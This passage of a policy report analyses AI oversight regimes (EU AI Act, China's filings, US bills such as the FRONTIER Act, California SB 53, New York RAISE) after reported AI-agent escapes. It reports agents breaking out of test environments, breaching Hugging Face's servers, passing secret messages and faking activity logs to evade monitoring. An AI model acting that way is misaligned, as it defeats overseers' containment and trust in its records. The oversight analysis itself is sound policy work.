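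Virkkunen gave the scientific panel more detail on 9 October. The questions on security included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent the companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

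It is not entirely clear how these requests relate to the August ones, since Virkkunen described both in almost the same words. According to Bloomberg's sources, the approach to the two companies came in October and had a narrower subject, namely details of the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

The finding that the volunteered documents were insufficient gives some support to those who favour compulsion. The companies provided them before any duty to answer questions was enforceable, and the Commission still wanted more. The support is limited because nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows what was missing. The companies might have been evasive, or they might have answered questions that the Commission was not asking.

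In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission had not yet demanded access to either company's models, about four months after gaining the power to do so.

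Opening proceedings would only begin the formal stage. Preliminary findings, the company's reply and perhaps an appeal would follow. Proceedings also carry a political risk. The Next Web reported that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

### Does the Act reach a model under test?

The companies may have a good legal defence, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service, and both companies' agents got out during tests. Several lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the Act, and they have a point on a plain reading of the text. The purpose of the exclusion also supports them. Developers are supposed to look for dangerous behaviour before release, and the risk of fines for what a test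 turned up would give them a reason to look less hard.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation and expects it to produce the first court fights. The interpretation depends on an effect in the EU, which would explain why the Commission reportedly asked about EU-based victims.

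The exclusion does not mention escape. The nearest provision is an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does cover and defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect reliable data. An agent breaking into another company's servers fits this definition poorly, since nobody intended the break-in and the developer was trying to contain the agent.

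The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. A company that uses its strongest model in its own business in Europe may therefore come under the Act before selling it to anyone. This supports the Commission's authority over internal use, which is a different activity from a contained test.

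The Commission's argument is probably strongest for models that were already on sale, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies to developers whose models are on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The phrase "before a company places them on the market" does little to help OpenAI if the version of Sol that escaped was already on sale in Europe, but the lawyers' reading looks stronger if that version was unreleased. Public accounts do not make clear which it was. Both companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to reduce risks and report incidents, so they would have to explain why those commitments did not cover a test that went wrong.

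The dispute may matter more for penalties than for gathering information. Even if the test itself is exempt, the Commission can ask how a company contains its models when the answer bears on the safety of products already sold in Europe. Both companies have replied to the requests, and the dispute over the law's reach is likely to come to court only if the Commission tries to fine a company.

Under both readings, the Act is weak at the point where these incidents began. The lawyers' reading would keep the Commission out of the laboratory, and the Commission official's would let it in only after a model had escaped and caused damage, too late to check the safeguards meant to contain it.

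### China's assessment and filing before release

China has the main system in force that requires an official check before public release. It is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, including general chatbots open to the public, to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

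A filing works much more like an approval than a notice. The company assesses its own service and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and tests the model before passing the case to the national regulator. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the process. A business that builds on a model that has already completed it can usually register locally instead.

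The 2024 version of the technical standard for the assessment, published by the national cybersecurity standards committee, listed 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" first. The company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. It also had to show that the model refused at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

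The second refusal test is a good idea because it stops a company from passing with a model that declines to discuss anything. But the questions mostly concern what a model will say, and a model could pass them all while being very good at finding flaws in other people's software. AISI and CAISI test for dangerous abilities of that kind.

The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Its leaders included Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, but the report is not an official statement of the Chinese government.

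Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, officials can still inspect a service after its release, and the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. Officials can also make a provider that breaks the rules suspend its service.

China's experience gives advocates of compulsory testing in democracies fairly solid evidence that a check before release need not stop companies from releasing models. The CAC had recorded 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. It is much harder to tell whether the check makes models safer in the sense that Western evaluators mean, because the system exists in large part to control political speech and regulators do not publish the failures.

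Like the AI Act, the Interim Measures are limited in their coverage of unreleased systems. They do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If an unreleased Chinese agent broke out of a test, its developer might well have broken other Chinese laws, but the filing system would not have required anyone to examine the agent beforehand.

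### Two bills in the US Congress

Neither of the American bills has become law. Both would go further than the AI Act in one respect, by requiring developers to deal with the government before releasing a model to the public. The June executive order rules out such a requirement in its voluntary scheme.

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write regulations defining which models are covered, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified one, a developer would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

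The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. In general, the developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government failed to finish the required review in time, the developer could deploy it without waiting.

That last rule addresses the concern that a slow agency could hold a product back for months by doing nothing, and it makes the government bear the consequences of delay. It also means that a short-staffed agency would let models through without finding that they were safe. If the review period started before the developer had handed everything over, the developer could benefit from being slow, and regulations would need to prevent that.

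Thirty days is at least longer than the three weeks that Charnock and colleagues thought too short for designing new tests. Sixty days would allow much more testing, but it is a long wait for a company whose competitors release models every few months.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. In November, Gottheimer was already talking about legislation in the next Congress.

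Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the original AI Act, would have to take part. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

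A developer would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the model's architecture on request. Officials would attack the model with techniques at least as strong as those they expected from real attackers, and would arrange independent assessments and blind tests where feasible. They would look for signs of loss of control, "scheming behavior", threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and serious harm to civil liberties and competition. This remit is much wider than the NSA's would be, and parts of it seem hard to test. For example, a model's effect on competition depends on who sells it and to whom.

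A developer could not deploy a covered model, or publish its weights, without complying with the programme. Biometric Update describes no pass mark, so a company that handed over everything and received an alarming report would apparently remain free to release the model. The Energy Department would use the results to advise Congress and, within 360 days, would have to submit a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. One clause calls for options that include "potential nationalization" if artificial superintelligence looks likely.

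The bill is best understood as a way to make companies supply evidence that Congress could later use to decide what to regulate. Hawley said it would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". On that view, it is reasonable for the bill to set no pass mark, because nobody yet knows what it should be. The drawback is that a model could do badly in testing and still go on sale soon afterwards.

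The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation. At the minimum rate, a full year of violations would cost $365 million, while the EU's maximum fine for a company like Alphabet is more than €9 billion. Biometric Update's view that the penalty would stop the largest companies from treating fines as a business cost is therefore doubtful. The prohibition on deployment would probably deter companies more, if courts were ready to enforce it.

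Critics also object to the threshold. Training compute is easier to observe than ability, but better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, and some dangerous systems may fall below the threshold. Daniel Ho of Stanford University considers testing before deployment important but insufficient, and wants the government to pair it with reports of problems that occur afterwards. The bill would have the Energy Department update Congress every year but would not set up a standing system for reporting incidents.

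## Private assessors licensed by government

Testing by agreement and testing by law both put public officials in charge of the tests. A government could instead license private experts to do the testing, supervise them and bar those who do it badly. Congress made a similar choice about company accounts in 1933, when it required firms selling shares to the public to have independent accountants certify their books.

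The first argument for licensing private assessors is that they can afford expert staff. Few people can tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding it, and AI companies pay those people far more than a civil service can. A private assessor can cover such salaries by charging developers whatever the work costs. Similarly, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the standards body he wants the United States to set up would need large sums, mostly from industry, to recruit top technical staff and pay for the computing power that large tests use.

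Private assessors may also adapt faster than officials who have to write rules. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act, the main American bill of this kind, for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed assessors, expects them to compete by improving their methods. This flexibility matters a good deal because a test becomes useless once models learn to recognise it.

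Supporters also want assessors to have some distance from politics, and CAISI's experience in 2026 supports their case. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) recounts that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because of past work at Anthropic. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, export controls imposed in June led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time. Anthropic thought the controls excessive. A private assessor would be only one step removed from such disputes, because the official who grants and revokes the licences would answer to the same president.

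### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill's term for a licensed assessor is "independent verification organization", or IVO.

Under the bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. The auditor needs no licence, but neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

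Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years must hire a licensed assessor, and few companies are likely to meet both thresholds. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the link to spending as a way to spare smaller innovators the paperwork. But a company could match the leaders while spending less than $10 billion, and it would never have to hire an assessor. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is strange because the bill also tells the department to take account of more efficient algorithms when it sets them, and better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold.

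The assessor must judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

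Weighing a new medicine against a small chance of a mass killing requires a value judgment as well as technical analysis. British MPs wanted ministers to decide how much risk society should accept. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of that decision to a private firm, within whatever minimum requirements the Commerce Department sets.

To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The under secretary must revoke the licence if the assessor loses its independence, departs materially from its plan or lets its methods become obsolete. An assessor also loses its licence if it approves a model that turns out to be inadequately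 protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

### What the assessor sees and who gets the report

A developer must give its assessor timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer may impose only narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules, and the assessor must describe any material limit on access in its report. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. A licensed assessor would be in a far stronger position than the researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI.

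At least once every six months, the assessor sends a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company therefore cannot negotiate changes to the final text before officials see it, though the bill does not forbid the assessor from discussing a draft with the company.

After receiving a report, the company has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will make the recommended corrections. The assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the department that opinion and a summary of the main findings. If the assessor later concludes that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The department can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or to check whether another assessor can reproduce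 a result.

The recommendations are not clearly binding. The bill would fine a company for failing to hire an assessor, withholding records or misleading the department, but it does not list ignoring recommendations as a violation. Commerce must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those might make some of them binding. The bill also does not tie assessments to releases, as the compulsory testing bills do. A company could release a new model between two reports, and the assessor would have to notice the change.

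The findings reach other people by several routes:

- **The public** gets a summary and a redacted copy on the company's website within 30 days. The company may remove trade secrets, security details and the like, but must describe and justify what it took out.
- **The US attorney general** can ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it, as the under secretary can. The bill puts no restriction on how prosecutors may use them.
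- **State attorneys general** who opt in also receive reports. Whether theirs are complete is unclear, because one clause entitles them to the assessor's reports and another tells the company to send them the redacted version.

Any of these officials can ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. The under secretary has 30 days to decide and may read the full report in private. Journalists and campaigners cannot request a review, and the bill exempts reports and supporting material held by Commerce from the federal freedom-of-information law. They would see only what the company published and any redacted text that officials made it restore.

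Assessors also get broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue them only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, so businesses could not recover financial losses from them. Victims must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and the law treats an assessor that followed the rules as not having committed it.

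Immunity has a practical purpose, since a single claim could bankrupt a small assessor and insurers might refuse to cover it. But in the sponsors' statement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, promises a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", and immunity removes one of the usual ways to hold them accountable. Accountability would depend almost entirely on the threat of losing the licence. The bill forbids assessors to knowingly misrepresent their findings but sets no fine for doing so, although general law on false statements to federal officials would still apply.

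### Emergency orders

An assessor that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but only after making a written finding, with facts and reasons, that the risk is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, this test may be easier to meet than the word "emergency" suggests.

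If there is no time for a full finding, the secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary may skip both if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, which the secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

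Four congressional committees receive a copy of every order, with the reasons for it, within three days. They also receive a report every six months on how the secretary is using the power.

Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, so a company could lose its main product for about six weeks before a court considered whether the facts justified the order. Challenges to final orders go to the federal district court in Washington, which can set an order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring up to ten years in prison.

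In return, companies get some protection against ad hoc government intervention. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes these orders as the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably stop officials from using export controls to restrict a model if its danger were a substantial part of their reason. A control aimed at keeping technology from China might still be allowed.

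### What the Commerce Department could not do itself

Under the July text, Commerce could read an assessor's files, order a second assessment and collect incident reports. It would have no subpoena power and no testing unit, so it could not question an engineer under oath or run the model. If every assessor missed a danger, the secretary would have little independent means of finding it, and the emergency power would go unused.

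Incident reports would help somewhat. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including loss of control of a model. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted, though it did not under California's narrower law.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, gave a larger role to CAISI, the government's own testing body. CAISI would have licensed the assessors and received their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The July bill gives both jobs to the under secretary and does not mention CAISI. It would not stop CAISI from testing models under its agreements, but a department that relied on those agreements would again need the companies' permission.

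In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November Trahan circulated an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. No bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill faces the same January deadline as the American AI Security Act.

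Companies have also agreed to private audits without licensing. The accord that AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September names no auditors and provides for no penalties or supervising agency, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts the companies' freedom to choose unlicensed auditors as an advantage, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise. That would help if a company hired no auditor, but it would do much less if the company hired a lenient one, which is the problem that licensing is meant to solve.

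### Two proposals for a FINRA for AI

Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would compete for developers' business. The alternative is a single body funded by all developers, which would leave them no choice of assessor. This body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

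Hassabis published his version on 14 July 2026. The body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the body would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rules could cover open and foreign models as well as closed American ones, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. It would at first develop tests jointly with those companies, but Hassabis wants it to develop its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them.

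Demis Hassabis hoped to see the watchdog operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency to a private body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wanted the agency to be modeled on the aviation regulator and able to block releases from its first day. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted a voluntary start on pragmatic grounds but told Kahn's readers that it needed a precise timetable for becoming mandatory.

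The Treasury had been working on a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop. An independent regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. When Bloomberg described the plan in July, the White House chief of staff was reviewing it and the president had not yet seen it. Officials still had to decide which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC has experience supervising a private regulator but no obvious expertise in AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies.

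### How FINRA gets answers

In 1938, Congress allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the following year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

FINRA has no subpoena power, but its Rule 8210 requires member firms and their brokers to hand over records and give testimony, under oath if FINRA asks. Anyone who refuses faces suspension and eventually a bar from the industry, which ends most brokers' careers. The threat works because a firm generally cannot deal in securities with the public unless it belongs to FINRA, and its brokers must register individually. The rule does not apply to outsiders such as customers or banks.

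An AI body could copy only part of this. If developers needed its approval to sell a model, it could make cooperation a condition of approval and keep companies that refused to answer its questions out of the American market. It would not have that power during Hassabis's voluntary phase. It would also have little power over individuals, since engineers don't need a licence to train a model. Unless Congress required key staff to register, a researcher who refused to discuss a failed safeguard would put the employer's product at risk but not their own career.

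FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said so, Kahn reports, and Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, thinks some large brokerages find the occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, though the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it also has an interest in the matter.

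Better evidence comes from the Nasdaq market, where two economists noticed in 1994 that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers had failed to police its own dealers. It made the association spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The industry had captured its regulator to a considerable degree, and a public agency with its own investigators corrected this, but only after outsiders using public price data had reported the pricing pattern.

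This supports the argument in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) that such bodies can do only a narrow job under public oversight and cannot replace it. But industry money does not explain every failure. Examiners from FINRA and from the SEC, a government agency, visited Bernard Madoff's firm, and both missed the largest known Ponzi scheme.

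### Company auditors before and after 2002

Licensed AI assessors would resemble company auditors more than FINRA, because the firm being assessed would choose and pay its assessor. Critics say licensing cannot remove this conflict of interest. An assessor who upsets a client may lose the contract, and there are so few very large developers that each client would matter a great deal.

In 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked a leading accountant testifying before senators who would audit the auditors. The accountant answered, "Our conscience." For decades the profession mostly supervised itself. Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and the private board that oversaw these reviews had no power to punish anyone.

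Private auditing failed badly at Enron. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A few weeks later Deloitte, another large accounting firm, gave Andersen a clean review.

Congress responded in July 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members the SEC appoints. Listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so the auditors do not control its budget. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and can demand documents and testimony from any registered firm, which may lose its registration for refusing. The same law banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to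 a committee of independent directors, though the company under audit still pays the auditor.

The results are mixed. In 46% of the audits that the board's inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the failure rate across all audits is presumably lower. The board has also had trouble with its own independence. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which it obtained through people it had hired from the board. Still, the inspections have exposed failures, whereas before 2002 the public had to rely on the profession's own account of the quality of its work.

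Defenders of the FRONTIER Act can point to improvements on pre-Enron auditing. The government receives the assessor's findings at the same time as the company, an assessor can lose its licence for bad approvals, and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, must report every year on whether assessors are independent. The bill also requires Commerce to write conflict-of-interest rules, which could ban assessors from selling other services to the developers they assess.

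The bill omits two protections that Congress thought necessary for auditors. First, company managers could choose the assessor themselves, and nothing in the text would stop them from replacing a strict one with a licensed rival whose methods were easier to satisfy. Each assessor would propose its own standards, whereas accountants work to common ones. Second, the bill creates no inspectorate to review the assessors' work, although Commerce could perhaps set one up by regulation. Commerce could order a repeat assessment, which is a partial substitute, but another private assessor would carry it out, and would probably want business from the same few companies.

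## Mandatory reports, attorneys general and congressional subpoenas

Some supporters of AI oversight think a government needs neither a testing office nor licensed assessors. They think the law should require developers to publish how they manage the gravest risks and to report serious accidents, and that officials who already have subpoena powers should punish developers who lie. California passed the first such law for frontier models in 2025, and it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

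*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) presents the approach as a solution to a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that developers have room to experiment when a law sets no fixed technical requirements and doesn't require approval before release.

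The approach also suits prosecutors. State lawyers are not well equipped to decide how safe a model should be, but they can show that a company's conduct contradicted its statements, which is a common claim in consumer-protection law. When a company has to publish its safety practices, prosecutors can check whether it follows them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Prosecutors who rely on these will usually act only after harm has occurred, and they have few staff who can interpret a model's logs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California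 Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These hires would help the office understand the documents it receives, but they could not replace a team that tests models.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

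Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

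Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. Most of the required contents are routine, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

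Some information goes privately to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces defines four kinds of incident:

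- theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines in nearly the same words as the FRONTIER Act;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

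Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt. The California Legislature narrowed the definition while considering the bill, limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosures.

California's public records law exempts incident reports, the summaries on internal use and whistleblowers' reports. OES and the attorney general may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, OES must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines the details of incidents.

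Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, and a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation, even if it turns out to be wrong. Certain employees can also sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic risk. This protection matters more than it would under most laws because SB 53 does not provide for inspections, and an insider may be the only person able to say that a report is missing.

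### SB 53 in its first year

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of OES said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the later disclosures about agents from Anthropic and Meta. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

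The breach comes closest to the fourth kind of incident. About two weeks after the hearing, the outside researchers whom OpenAI had let in reported that its agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so OpenAI could not easily argue that it was designed to bring out deception. A prosecutor would still have to prove a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would be difficult because the break-in hurt nobody.

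The company initially decides whether an incident qualifies. OES must review the reports it receives from developers, but it has no obvious way to learn of incidents that a developer wrongly fails to report. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the state if it knew who had attacked it.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. That would address the problem the breach revealed. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as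 reviving parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

California has apparently not yet penalised anyone under SB 53. OES's first annual report is due at the start of 2027. By then, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The department does not have to review the definition of an incident, which is the one that failed in 2026.

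### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which brought the act close to SB 53.

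A company that complies with California's publication rules will have little more to write for New York. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's RAISE Act gives companies much less time to report an incident, 72 hours. But its list of reportable incidents, set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, closely follows California's, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might also go unreported in New York.

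The larger difference is that New York is creating a dedicated supervisory office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that this office will receive developers' reports, whereas the original bill gave the attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols. The office can also write rules, which it might use to specify when a company should report deception by a model, without waiting for the legislature.

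The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the original maximums as $10 million and $30 million. Large developers must also file basic disclosures, such as who they are and where they do business, and pay $1,000 for each day they fail to do so.

New York has thus partly created the new agency that this approach was supposed to make unnecessary. The office has a narrow job and no duty to test models, but a standing staff that reads every filing should notice gaps sooner than a prosecutor with hundreds of other cases. The federal government may still end the experiment early in both states. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that aimed to block state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its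 AI models*.

### State attorneys general

Attorneys general can investigate AI companies without a special AI law. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws let the attorney general demand documents before filing a case.

Attorneys general used these powers heavily in 2026. A coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about matters including its advertising, use of data and treatment of minors, days after news that the company had filed confidentially to go public, Tom's Hardware reported. Florida opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI in April and later sued the company and its chief executive. California began investigating xAI in January over sexually explicit images that its Grok model made of people without their consent.

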